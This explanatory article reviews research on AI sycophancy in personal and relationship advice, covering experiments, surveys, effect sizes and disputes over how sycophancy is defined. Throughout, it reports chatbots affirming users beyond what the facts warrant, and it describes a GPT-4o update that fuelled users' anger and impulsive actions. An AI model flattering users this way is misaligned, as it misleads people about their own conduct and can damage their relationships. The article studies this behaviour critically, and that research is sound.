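# Effects of AI disagreement and criticism on users' relationships and wellbeing

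## What it means for an AI system to affirm, challenge or contradict a user

People mostly use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for work and for looking things up, but a sizeable minority also bring them quarrels, break-ups and doubts about their own behaviour. A reply can support the user's view, question it or not address it. Researchers have found that chatbots often support it, and they call excessive agreement *sycophancy*. Whether people would be better off with more disagreement is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of disagreement.

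An *affirming reply* endorses the user's action or view. For example, if a user skipped a friend's wedding after a quarrel and asks a chatbot whether that was right, the chatbot could write, "You were right to stay away. Nobody should have to smile through a whole day for someone who has treated them badly. You put yourself first, and that takes courage."

A *neutral reply* sets out several perspectives without endorsing or disputing the user's. The AI could also write: "People would see this differently. Some would stay away to avoid bringing a quarrel to the wedding. Others would go, because a wedding happens once and a quarrel can wait. Your friend may have been hurt or relieved that you weren't there."

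A *challenging reply* questions, disputes or criticises what the user did or thinks: "I don't think you were right to miss the wedding over a quarrel that could have waited a week. Did you tell her beforehand that you weren't coming?"

A chatbot can also challenge the user more gently: "Of course you were still angry, and I can see why a day of smiling next to her felt unbearable. I'm less sure that staying away was fair to her. What do you think she made of it?" The first sentence is *emotional validation*, which means acknowledging that a feeling is understandable. A chatbot can do this without endorsing what the person did, and here it goes on to question whether staying away was fair. Someone who asks for a less agreeable AI might want either the blunt challenge or the gentle one, and the two may affect people differently.

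### Four things that pass for disagreement

Suppose the user adds that the friend never answered a message of apology, then pastes in a message thread that contains her answer. If the AI points this out, it is disagreeing about a fact that anyone can check by reading the thread. If it tells the user that it was unkind to stay away without a word, it is criticising the user's conduct. Messages can't settle whether that criticism is right, because it depends on a judgement about what friends owe each other.

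Suggesting that the friend may have taken the absence as the end of the friendship is milder still. It offers an alternative perspective on the event without judging it. If the user asks for a message telling all their mutual friends that the bride is to blame, the chatbot may decline to write it. A refusal withholds help but need not include criticism, just as a chatbot can criticise someone freely and then help them draft an apology.

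### When disagreement is warranted

Whether a reply is appropriate depends on the facts of the situation, not on its wording. Suppose a user stayed away from a friend's wedding after a quarrel. If the quarrel began when the friend hit the user, most impartial people would think it reasonable to stay away, so a reply affirming the decision would be appropriate and a blunt challenge would be badly misplaced. But the same affirming reply would be flattery if the quarrel was about the colour of a bridesmaid's dress and the user had promised to give a speech, then told nobody they weren't coming.

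*Warranted disagreement* is disagreement that an informed and impartial judge who knew both sides would share. *Sycophancy* is agreement with a user, or approval of one, beyond what the facts warrant. *Social sycophancy* is unwarranted approval of the user's actions, perspective or self-image, rather than of a false factual claim, and it is the danger in the wedding case. *Contrarianism* is the opposite of sycophancy, a tendency to disagree or find fault when the facts don't warrant it.

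The trouble is that the chatbot is never that judge. It has one side's account. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers at the company that makes Claude treat it as sycophantic when a model agrees that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them and has only that person's story to go on. The same reasoning counts against the flat "I don't think you were right", because the model has not heard what the friend did either. Asking "Did you tell her you weren't coming?" commits the chatbot to less and might bring out a fact that matters. (It still leaves the friend's side untold, and the user chooses what to answer.)

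### The dispute over defining sycophancy

Researchers do not agree on which behaviours count as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the model favours the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, tone and omission. Forty-four of the papers dealt with open agreement on checkable claims, as when a model drops a correct answer because the user objects. Twelve covered open praise of the user's character or abilities. Only one covered the implicit form of favouring the person, in which the model lowers its standards or defers to the user without explicit praise.

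The same researchers asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they agreed much less on what it is. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, while the reliability of the average across all 106 was 0.96. The experts therefore seem to share a sense of which behaviours are more sycophantic than others, but draw the boundary in different places.

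The experts were fairly sure about unwarranted praise (1.74 on average) and about a model that changes its position to match the user's in a conflict with someone else (1.34). Behaviours that favour the user as a person through tone or omitted criticism averaged 0.14, close to neutral. A warm reply to the wedding question that doesn't mention the friend's feelings might well pass.

These differences affect how models rank. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give way to objections on factual questions, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which scores replies to advice-seekers for validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. A benchmark that penalises indirectness could even mark down the neutral reply to the wedding question. A claim that a new model is "less sycophantic" is therefore hard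 to interpret without knowing which test was used.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* that sycophancy can be indistinguishable on the surface from politeness, empathy and rapport, which people want from a chatbot. They call a response sycophantic when three conditions all hold: the user expresses a belief, preference or self-image; the model shifts towards it; and the shift compromises accuracy or independent reasoning, or leaves out a correction that was due. To test the third condition, they ask whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective advisor would have said something materially different.

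By this rule, telling the user who skipped the wedding that their anger makes sense is ordinary empathy, provided the chatbot still raises the question of fairness. The affirming reply is sycophantic only if such an advisor would have withheld approval. This is a better test than counting agreeable phrases, but it is still difficult to apply because somebody has to decide what the advisor would have said about a quarrel that only one party has described.

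Experimenters often use a simpler definition. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning. The researchers set up one chatbot to affirm users, another to stay impartial and present several perspectives, and a third to question users' views and offer counterarguments. This makes the comparison clean, but the "sycophantic AI" affirms people whether or not they deserve it, so some of its replies may be fair rather than sycophantic. In their three-week study, the researchers reduced this problem by choosing topics in which the user had done, or was considering, something of questionable wisdom.

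### Why chat models lean towards agreement

Much of the lean towards agreement comes from training. Once a model can produce fluent text, developers have it answer many prompts, score the answers, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Part of the score reflects what people like, and people tend to like hearing that they are right. Of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% agreed that this sort of preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. By the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy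 in check. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them on to impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it on that basis. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. A click at the end of a chat can record that someone liked a reply, but not later effects, such as a friendship going cold the following month.

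### How many people ask

Two surveys from 2026, using different methods, found that roughly one in ten US adults uses AI for personal advice or support. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that about half used chatbots and one in ten used them for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that use for "emotional support or advice" declines with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64, and 2% of those 65 and over.

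Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a May poll, found that 27% of adult internet users had used AI for some social, emotional or personal purpose in the previous six months, a broad category that includes entertainment. Of that group, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices, or about 10% of all adult internet users.

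This figure varies quite a bit with the wording of the question. In the same group, 29% said they had used AI to talk about problems in their personal relationships (about 8% of internet users), while 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people (about 14%). The survey tables for *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) show that 42% of the women in the group and 35% of the men had asked for personal advice, as had 43% of those under 45 and 30% of those older.

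Other surveys give higher numbers, mostly because they cover broader uses or a narrower group of people. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 31% of British people who use these systems at least weekly turn to them for personal and emotional support. The UK AI Security Institute's figure of one in three British citizens, reported in eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025), includes companionship and social interaction as well as emotional support; 4% did this daily. In a RAND-led survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 from November 2025, 19.2% had used chatbots for mental health advice, according to Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults have sought mental health advice from AI chatbots* (2026). Mental health advice overlaps with relationship advice but is not the same.

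Anthropic collected a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Users wanted guidance on what to do in their personal lives in roughly 6% of these, and 12% of those guidance conversations were about relationships. Relationship guidance therefore made up under 1% of the filtered sample, or about 4,500 conversations, and Anthropic's own automatic classifier found sycophancy in a quarter of them. Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public, so these shares may not apply to other chatbots.

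In the Elon University survey, 35% of people who use AI for social or personal purposes said their bot at times agrees with them too much. But 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after an interaction, and only 17% said they often or sometimes feel judged.

### What studies measure, and how to read an effect size

Researchers track several outcomes besides whether users feel better. *Repair intention* is a person's stated willingness to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour after a conflict. It is measured by questionnaire, so it records what people say they will do, which may differ from what they actually do. Ibrahim and colleagues measured satisfaction with relationships by having participants rate their real-world social interactions on a seven-point scale. *Affective wellbeing* means how good or bad a person feels, and is also usually self-reported. A rating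 taken just after a chat reflects the person's mood, while one taken several weeks later is closer to how their life is going. Reliance on the AI includes how inclined people are to take their next problem to a chatbot instead of a friend.

The same reply can improve some of these outcomes and worsen others. Someone who gets the affirming reply might sleep well that night but never ring the friend, and might bring the next quarrel to the chatbot too.

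To compare results across different scales, researchers use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average):

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 among people with the affirming chatbot and 5.70 among people with the neutral one (d = 0.20). That 0.19-point gap implies a standard deviation of about 0.95. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random person from the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random person from the lower-scoring group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This rises to about 64% at a d of 0.5 and about 71% at 0.8.

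The size of d depends on which standard deviation is used to calculate it. For outcomes that they measured repeatedly, Ibrahim and colleagues used the standard deviation of participants' averages over the whole period. Good and bad weeks partly cancel out in these averages, so they tend to vary less than one-off ratings, which makes d larger. An effect of 0.2 from weekly ratings is therefore probably a little weaker than an effect of 0.2 from a single questionnaire. The value of d also doesn't show whether a change is welcome, since a rise in repair intention is good only if the user had something to repair.

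## What the experiments on affirmation compare

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reported the best-known evidence that affirming chatbots can damage relationships. The researchers counted how often chatbots side with their users, then ran three experiments in which 2,405 people received a reply that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. People who received the endorsement felt more in the right and less inclined to apologise than those who received the condemnation. That difference is solid, but it is much less clear whether the endorsement made people less willing to apologise or the condemnation made them more willing. The case for a more disagreeable AI depends a good deal on which of these happened.

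### How often the models sided with the user

For the count, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models three sets of prompts. The first held 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice, each paired with a reply written by a human. The second held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault, and in every post chosen the strangers had blamed the person posting. The third held 6,560 statements that mention doing or planning something harmful, such as copying an old supervisor's signature onto a document.

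Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint of the same work, describe how they scored the replies. GPT-4o labelled each reply to the advice requests and harmful statements as approving, disapproving, implicitly approving or neutral. The researchers kept only the replies with an explicit verdict and calculated:

action endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

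Human replies to the advice requests had an affirmation rate of 39%, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models averaged 47% on the harmful statements, which had no human rate for comparison.

On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. According to the preprint, they had to choose between two verdicts, so choosing at random would have given about 50%. Rates for individual models ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. When the team let the models answer at length, the average rose to 56%.

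The team ran its tests between March and August 2025 on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models (ones that anybody can download) from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. All these models are now old, and current ones may do better or worse than the rates reported here. The experiments on people are less dated, because the researchers decided which side the AI would take.

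### What "49% more often" means

The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* put this as "49 percent more likely than a human". By the counts in the preprint, the models averaged about 87% on the advice requests, and individual models ranged from 77% to 94%. Humans approved 39% of the time, and a rate literally 49% higher than that would be about 58%.

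The gap is in percentage points: the models approved 87% of the time and the humans 39%, a difference of 48 points. In relative terms, the models approved more than twice as often. The Decoder also reads the researchers' chart in percentage points, with each model 38 to 55 points above the human baseline.

The 49% figure seems to be higher than 48 because it includes the Reddit posts. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) attributes it to the advice requests and the Reddit posts together. Weighted by number of prompts, a 48-point gap on 3,027 prompts and a 51-point gap on 2,000 average to about 49. The 49% could hardly be a relative increase, since the Reddit posts were selected so that the human rate was zero.

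The 87% and the 39% cover only replies with an explicit verdict. On the advice requests, this excluded between 57% and 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. Across all replies to these requests, the humans explicitly approved in 12% and explicitly disapproved in 19%, while the models approved in 11% to 40% and disapproved in only 2% to 7%. Two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, approved about as rarely as the humans did, but all 11 disapproved far less often. The chatbots' lean towards the user therefore comes at least as much from less disapproval as from more approval, which the single figure of 49% doesn't show.

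### Which humans to compare with

The human replies came from professional advice columnists and from Reddit users whose comments had received the most votes. Shaoshuai Meng questioned that choice in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* in July 2026. Meng argued that popular comments and expert answers may not reflect how people deal with each other in real life, where "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng accepted that affirming replies reduced people's willingness to make amends, and regarded sycophancy as a predictable by-product of training models on what users prefer.

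A stranger on Reddit risks nothing by calling someone selfish, whereas a friend has to see that person again. If friends affirm each other about as often as chatbots do, the 48-point gap would reflect the bluntness of Reddit users more than any unusual tendency of AI to affirm.

Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. Users treat it as an adviser, an outside opinion, an editor and an assistant, often all at once, so any single human baseline is imperfect. The researchers had chosen people with no stake in the quarrel because many users expect a neutral outside view from AI. Judgements from online crowdworkers gave similar results. The researchers call it an open question whether people close to the user would differ more or less from the chatbots.

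The disagreement is about how common excessive affirmation is. It doesn't affect the experiments, which compare one AI reply with another and need no human baseline. Meng's other concern is more relevant to the experiments. Meng writes that a less sycophantic AI might also seem less empathetic and less useful, and that nobody has yet worked out how to balance support with constructive disagreement.

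### Two experiments with imagined quarrels

In study 2a, Cheng and colleagues had 804 people imagine themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. Forum users had blamed the poster in all four, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. In one dilemma, a man whose wife is six weeks pregnant tells his parents the news at his brother's house at Christmas, three weeks after his brother's wife has had a miscarriage. The brother's wife finds out and cries for the rest of the day.

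Some participants read a reply saying he had done nothing wrong and had handled things thoughtfully. Others read one saying he had been inconsiderate and should have waited. Everyone then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. Those who read the affirming reply scored about two points higher on being in the right and 1.34 points lower on willingness to make amends.

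The researchers also varied the tone, making half of the replies flat and machine-like and half informal and warm. The warm criticism opened like a friend trying to be honest and closed with encouragement and a heart, but it still told readers they were in the wrong. Tone made no significant difference to readers' intention to repair the relationship or their sense of being in the right. The researchers conclude that changing the style is unlikely to remedy sycophancy.

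This result leaves open whether a gentle challenge works as well as a blunt one, because the "warm" replies were chatty and personal, which isn't the same as emotionally validating. The estimate is also imprecise. According to the preprint, the effect of affirmation on repair intention could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.22 points weaker to 0.65 points stronger with the warm replies.

Study 2b used the flat replies again with 801 new participants, telling some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The label made no significant difference to how participants judged the quarrel, although they trusted the adviser more and rated the advice more highly when told it came from a person. Affirmation did more to reduce repair intention and strengthen the sense of being in the right among people who saw the adviser as more objective. Meng had asked about emotional validation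 and perceived authority. In a reply quoted by Simanaitis, the researchers pointed to their results on tone and objectivity and agreed that more work is needed to separate such factors.

### A live chat about a real quarrel

Study 3 came closer to ordinary use. Cheng and colleagues recruited people who could recall a conflict of their own similar to one of four examples, such as going to an ex's art show without telling a partner or leaving a sibling off the guest list for a party. They turned away 881 of the 1,713 volunteers because they had no similar experience. The final sample of 800 participants discussed their conflicts with GPT-4o over eight rounds.

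Hidden instructions directed the chatbot to treat the actions of about half the participants as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and those of the rest as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". In both versions, it had to stay polite and empathetic and could not suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it.

The table gives the estimated difference between the affirming and the disapproving reply in each experiment, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These intervals are roughly the range of values that are plausible given the data. The experiments measured trust on a scale from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

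| Affirming minus disapproving reply | Study 2a (imagined) | Study 2b (imagined) | Study 3 (live chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Repair intention | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
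| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Wish to use it again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

The effects were smaller when the quarrel was real. In study 3's live chats, repair intention was about 10% lower when the AI was affirming, which implies averages of roughly 4.4 and 4.9. Both are above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant still leaned towards making amends after eight rounds of approval. If the two groups were about equal in size, the difference is a Cohen's d of roughly 0.26, a small effect, compared with about 0.9 in study 2a by the same calculation. Study 3 found a larger effect on participants' sense of being in the right, with a d of about 0.63.

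Several differences could plausibly explain the drop. People who lived through a quarrel know things about it that no chatbot does, and they have usually made up their minds already. Participants who read imagined dilemmas had only a few lines of text and the AI's verdict to go on.

The pattern held when the researchers controlled for age, personality, attitudes to AI and other traits, so it doesn't seem limited to a few gullible people. All participants lived in the United States, though, and people elsewhere may have different ideas about when an apology is due. Participants also didn't seem to notice the slant, since according to Stanford, they rated the affirming and the disapproving AI as equally objective.

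### The missing neutral reply

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they studied sycophancy as a binary, in which the AI either validated the user's actions or disapproved of them. They included no neutral condition because, in their experience, people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two conditions came from the affirmation.

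Let A, N and C stand for average repair intention after an affirming, a neutral and a challenging reply. Then:

C − A = (N − A) + (C − N)

Study 3 compared a chatbot that affirmed users with one that criticised them. Scores were about 4.4 with the affirming chatbot and about 4.9 with the critical one, a gain of 0.49. The study had no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing affirmation and how much from adding criticism.

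Suppose that people would have averaged 4.9 after a neutral reply. Then N − A is 0.49 and C − N is zero. The whole difference would be harm from affirmation, and a developer could get the whole benefit by making the chatbot neutral rather than critical.

Now suppose they would have averaged 4.4. Then N − A is zero, and the criticism accounts for the entire 0.49 difference. Affirmation would have done no harm compared with a neutral reply, and a developer who removed the flattery without adding criticism would not have changed the average.

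They might also have averaged 5.1. N − A would then be 0.70, and criticism would have lowered repair intention by 0.21, perhaps because some people held to their position more firmly when the chatbot condemned them. A developer who made the chatbot challenge people would get a worse result than one who left it neutral. Study 3 would have had the same results in all of these cases.

The experiments also lack a baseline, since participants gave their ratings only after reading the reply or finishing the chat. When the researchers write that affirmation "reduced" willingness to repair, they mean that willingness was lower in the group that received affirmation than in the group that met with disapproval, though it may not have fallen in either.

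Participants' preference for the affirming AI is open to the same doubt. They liked a chatbot that called their behaviour reasonable better than one that called it morally unacceptable, which could reflect a taste for flattery or an ordinary dislike of scolding. (Some of it probably is a taste for flattery, because when Ibrahim and colleagues offered people a neutral chatbot too, a majority still chose the affirming one.)

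The criticism in study 3 also did not depend on whether the user was in the wrong. According to the preprint, the team picked conflicts in which reasonable arguments could support either side, then had the chatbot find against the user every time. Some of that criticism was no doubt fair, but only by chance, so the study comes closer to comparing sycophancy with contrarianism than with warranted disagreement. Studies 2a and 2b are better in this respect because their disapproving replies matched the forum's verdict. The chatbot in study 3 also could not suggest a next step unprompted, so many people may have received a judgement without advice, which most of us would not call constructive. They still leaned further towards apologising, which suggests that people tend to follow an AI's verdict whether or not the facts support it.

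### Clues about the neutral reply

N may lie close to A, because a neutral reply may affect people much as approval does if they read it as approval. Even trained annotators had trouble telling the two apart when they checked GPT-4o's labels for the preprint. They agreed with each other on 84% of replies when choosing between explicit approval and disapproval, but on only 49% when implicit approval and neutrality were also options.

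Other findings in the same work support the opposite conclusion. The affirming replies seldom mentioned the other person in the quarrel or their perspective. In the live chats, fewer than one in ten of the affirming chatbot's messages raised that perspective, while the disapproving chatbot raised it much more often. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may be why affirmation is associated with a weaker intention to repair the relationship, though the analysis was exploratory. If they are right, a neutral reply could provide much of the benefit of criticism, because it is meant to present the other person's side.

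Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, later tried to separate the effect of affirmation from the effect of not being challenged. They built a neutral chatbot by having a model draft replies without instructions about which side to take, then removing any remaining validating language in a second pass. In a supplementary study, 1,099 participants had a single conversation about a conflict with either this chatbot or an affirming one. The affirming chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or reduce their perspective-taking, compared with the neutral one.

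N − A looks close to zero on these outcomes. This counts against the idea that affirmation harms relationships by narrowing the user's view, and makes it more likely that disapproval caused a good part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. But the supplementary study measured blame and perspective-taking, not repair intention. Somebody can see a friend's side and not blame her, yet still feel no need to apologise after a chatbot has approved of what they did.

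The study could also have missed a small effect. If the researchers split their participants evenly between the two chatbots, a study of this size would usually detect a d of 0.2 but would miss a d of 0.1 more than half the time. An effect half the size of study 3's effect on repair intention would fall between those two values. The evidence so far slightly favours the view that affirmation on its own does less than the headlines imply.

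### Why repair intention is not repair

Even if N were known, it would be an average of questionnaire answers. According to the preprint, the score is based on how far participants agreed with three statements: that they should apologise, that they should do something to make things better, and that they should change aspects of themselves so it wouldn't happen again. The word "should" makes these sound more like judgements about what a person owes than plans to act. People who have just heard from an AI that they behaved badly can easily agree that they should apologise and then never do so.

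Writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box, so the messages that participants wrote are a step closer to behaviour. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of people in the disapproving condition apologised or admitted fault, against 50% in the affirming condition. But this analysis was exploratory too, and the paper describes the writing task only for the imagined dilemmas, so the messages were addressed to people who were not part of the writer's life. Participants in study 2a also had to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, minutes after the AI had answered that question, and some may have repeated its answer.

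The quarrels in study 3 were real but in the past, and the researchers do not report whether any participants contacted the other person afterwards. After the chat, the researchers told participants that the AI's stance had been part of the experiment and was not a judgement of what they had done. This debriefing would have weakened any effect on how people behaved later.

A higher score isn't always better, either. Every apology raises the score, even one from a person who was owed an apology instead, and some participants in the ambiguous conflicts of study 3 must have been in that position. The researchers kept to fairly low-stakes quarrels and avoided clear-cut cases such as physical abuse. Outside the laboratory, someone with a controlling partner might agree wholeheartedly that they should change themselves so that the conflict never happens again, and would be worse off for it.

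Cheng and colleagues report no measure of participants' wellbeing or of how their relationships fared after the experiment. When they call the effects of affirmation harmful, they assume that a person who feels less in the right and more inclined to apologise is more likely to get along with others. That is probably true for many everyday quarrels.

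## How people respond in one conversation with a challenging AI

Cheng and colleagues measured people's views after a chatbot had approved or disapproved of their behaviour, but not how they reached those views. Someone whom a chatbot has just contradicted probably first considers whether it knows enough to judge and is being fair. They also may or may not feel understood. Then they may think the criticism over, argue against it or close the window. Experiments cover some of these steps well and others hardly at all.

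### Does the critic seem competent?

An AI loses some credibility when its reply is critical or gushing. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write replies to conflicts at five levels of approval. The lowest level questioned the user's perspective, the next was neutral, and the third gave mild support. At the fourth, the AI took the user's side and praised them, and at the fifth it glorified them. About 500 people rated replies to personal conflicts, and another 500 rated replies to conflicts at work. They trusted the AI less, and thought it less competent, towards the two ends of the range than in between.

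Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the affirming chatbot's competence more than the disapproving one's. Yu and Rau's inverted U could explain that result if ordinary approval is closer to the peak of the curve than disapproval is. But Yu and Rau's participants read about conflicts in which they had no stake, whereas users who have just read a chatbot's judgment that they were unkind have a motive to doubt it.

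Agreement can also reduce trust when people can check the answer. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, those whose model went along with factual errors relied on it only 58% of the time. Their stated trust fell during the task, while trust rose in the comparison group. Users who ask about a quarrel have no comparable way to detect flattery, because they have no correct answer to check against.

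Whether an AI keeps to its own position also affects how much people trust it, and the direction of the effect depends on how friendly the AI is. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) gave 224 people a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral in manner, and that either adapted its stance to theirs or kept its own. People found the complimentary chatbot less authentic and trusted it less when it adapted its stance, while adapting had the opposite effect for the neutral chatbot.

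Suppose a chatbot criticises a user for missing a friend's wedding, and the user objects that the friend deserved it. If a reserved chatbot then drops the criticism, it may seem open to reason, even though the user has offered no new facts. Sun and Wang regard this as a way to manipulate people into trusting a model beyond its abilities. Their results suggest that a friendly chatbot would do better to stand by its criticism.

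### Does it seem fair?

The best-known experiments on this point concern politics. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied conversations about divisive topics such as gun rights and abortion. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first reported how much they supported gun control and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot with no special instructions, one told to validate their beliefs or one told to challenge them. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* reports roughly 3,000 participants across three experiments and also mentions control conditions.

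People saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants, by contrast, rated the affirming and disapproving chatbots as equally objective. The results may differ because a chatbot arguing the other side on guns resembles a political opponent, and people already have a low opinion of political opponents, or because Cheng and colleagues told their disapproving chatbot to stay polite and empathetic. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

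People are better at noticing flattery when they have something to compare it with. Yu and Rau's participants each rated replies to a series of conflicts, and they rated the replies as more sycophantic at each higher level of intended sycophancy. Someone who asks one chatbot about one quarrel has no such comparison and may mistake approval for an honest judgment.

Perceived bias also differs somewhat from perceived motive. A user may think that a critical friend is one-sided but means well, and that a machine has no intentions at all. In six studies with 3,341 people, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that how people receive an AI's support after a rude remark or a social slight depends partly on how capable of feeling they expect an AI to be. The studies examined comfort rather than criticism, but the same expectations could make criticism easier to take, because a machine holds no grudge,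 or easier to dismiss, because it has no experience of losing a friend. No experiment has directly tested what motives users attribute to an AI that criticises them.

### Does the user feel understood?

Disagreement makes people feel less listened to, even when the listening is just as good. *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* reports 11 studies of conversations between people, with 3,396 adults. The researchers held the listener's behaviour constant or varied it separately. After the conversation, they varied whether the listener agreed with the speaker, so this couldn't have changed how anyone had listened. Speakers still consistently rated those who disagreed as worse listeners.

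If people judge chatbots the same way, they will view a challenging AI somewhat less favorably just because it disagrees, however attentive its replies are. An experiment that gave every user the same attentive chat and changed only the AI's verdict at the end would measure this effect. The available experiments instead change how the AI words its disagreement, and they show that wording has a very large effect on whether an AI seems to listen.

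### One disagreement in three wordings

*Conversational receptiveness* means using language that shows thoughtful engagement with an opposing view. A receptive speaker acknowledges the other person's point, hedges their own claims and avoids flatly negating what the other person says. *Active listening* overlaps with receptiveness and adds behaviours such as paraphrasing and asking questions. In *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, Minson, Yeomans and colleagues studied how receptiveness spreads from one side of a disagreement to the other.

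*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments from early 2025, one with 508 Democrats and Republicans and one with 527 people recruited to match the US population on age, gender and race. Participants rated their views on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. They then wrote at least three sentences about the issue on which their view was most extreme, and a chatbot running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, argued against them. A control group talked to a chatbot about firefighters. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

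If a participant wrote that the government should close the deficit entirely by cutting spending, the blunt chatbot might have answered, "You're wrong. Cuts alone won't close the deficit, because voters refuse to give up the biggest programmes. Taxes have to rise."

A receptive version could be: "I see why you'd start with spending, and some of it is hard to defend. Cuts alone might not be enough, though, because many voters want to keep the biggest programmes. Some tax rises may be needed too."

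The version with active listening would add at the end, "You seem worried that the government would only spend the extra money. Have I understood that correctly? Is there any programme you'd want to protect?"

All three chatbots make the same case for higher taxes. In the second experiment, participants rated how well their chatbot had listened, and the listening chatbot scored far higher than the blunt one (d = 3.50). Almost everyone who talked to the listening chatbot gave it a higher rating than the average person gave the blunt one. An AI can evidently contradict people on a subject they care about and still seem like a good listener to them.

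The table compares the listening chatbot with the other two on later outcomes, pooled over both experiments. The figures are Cohen's d, and positive numbers favour the listening chatbot.

| Outcome | Compared with the firefighter chat | Compared with the blunt chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Less extreme opinion | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Kinder description of people who disagree | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Warmer feelings towards people who disagree | 0.23 | 0.55 |
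| More receptive wording in the participant's own messages | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| More willing to talk to a person who disagrees | not compared | 0.29 |
| More willing to talk to the same chatbot again | not compared | 1.35 |

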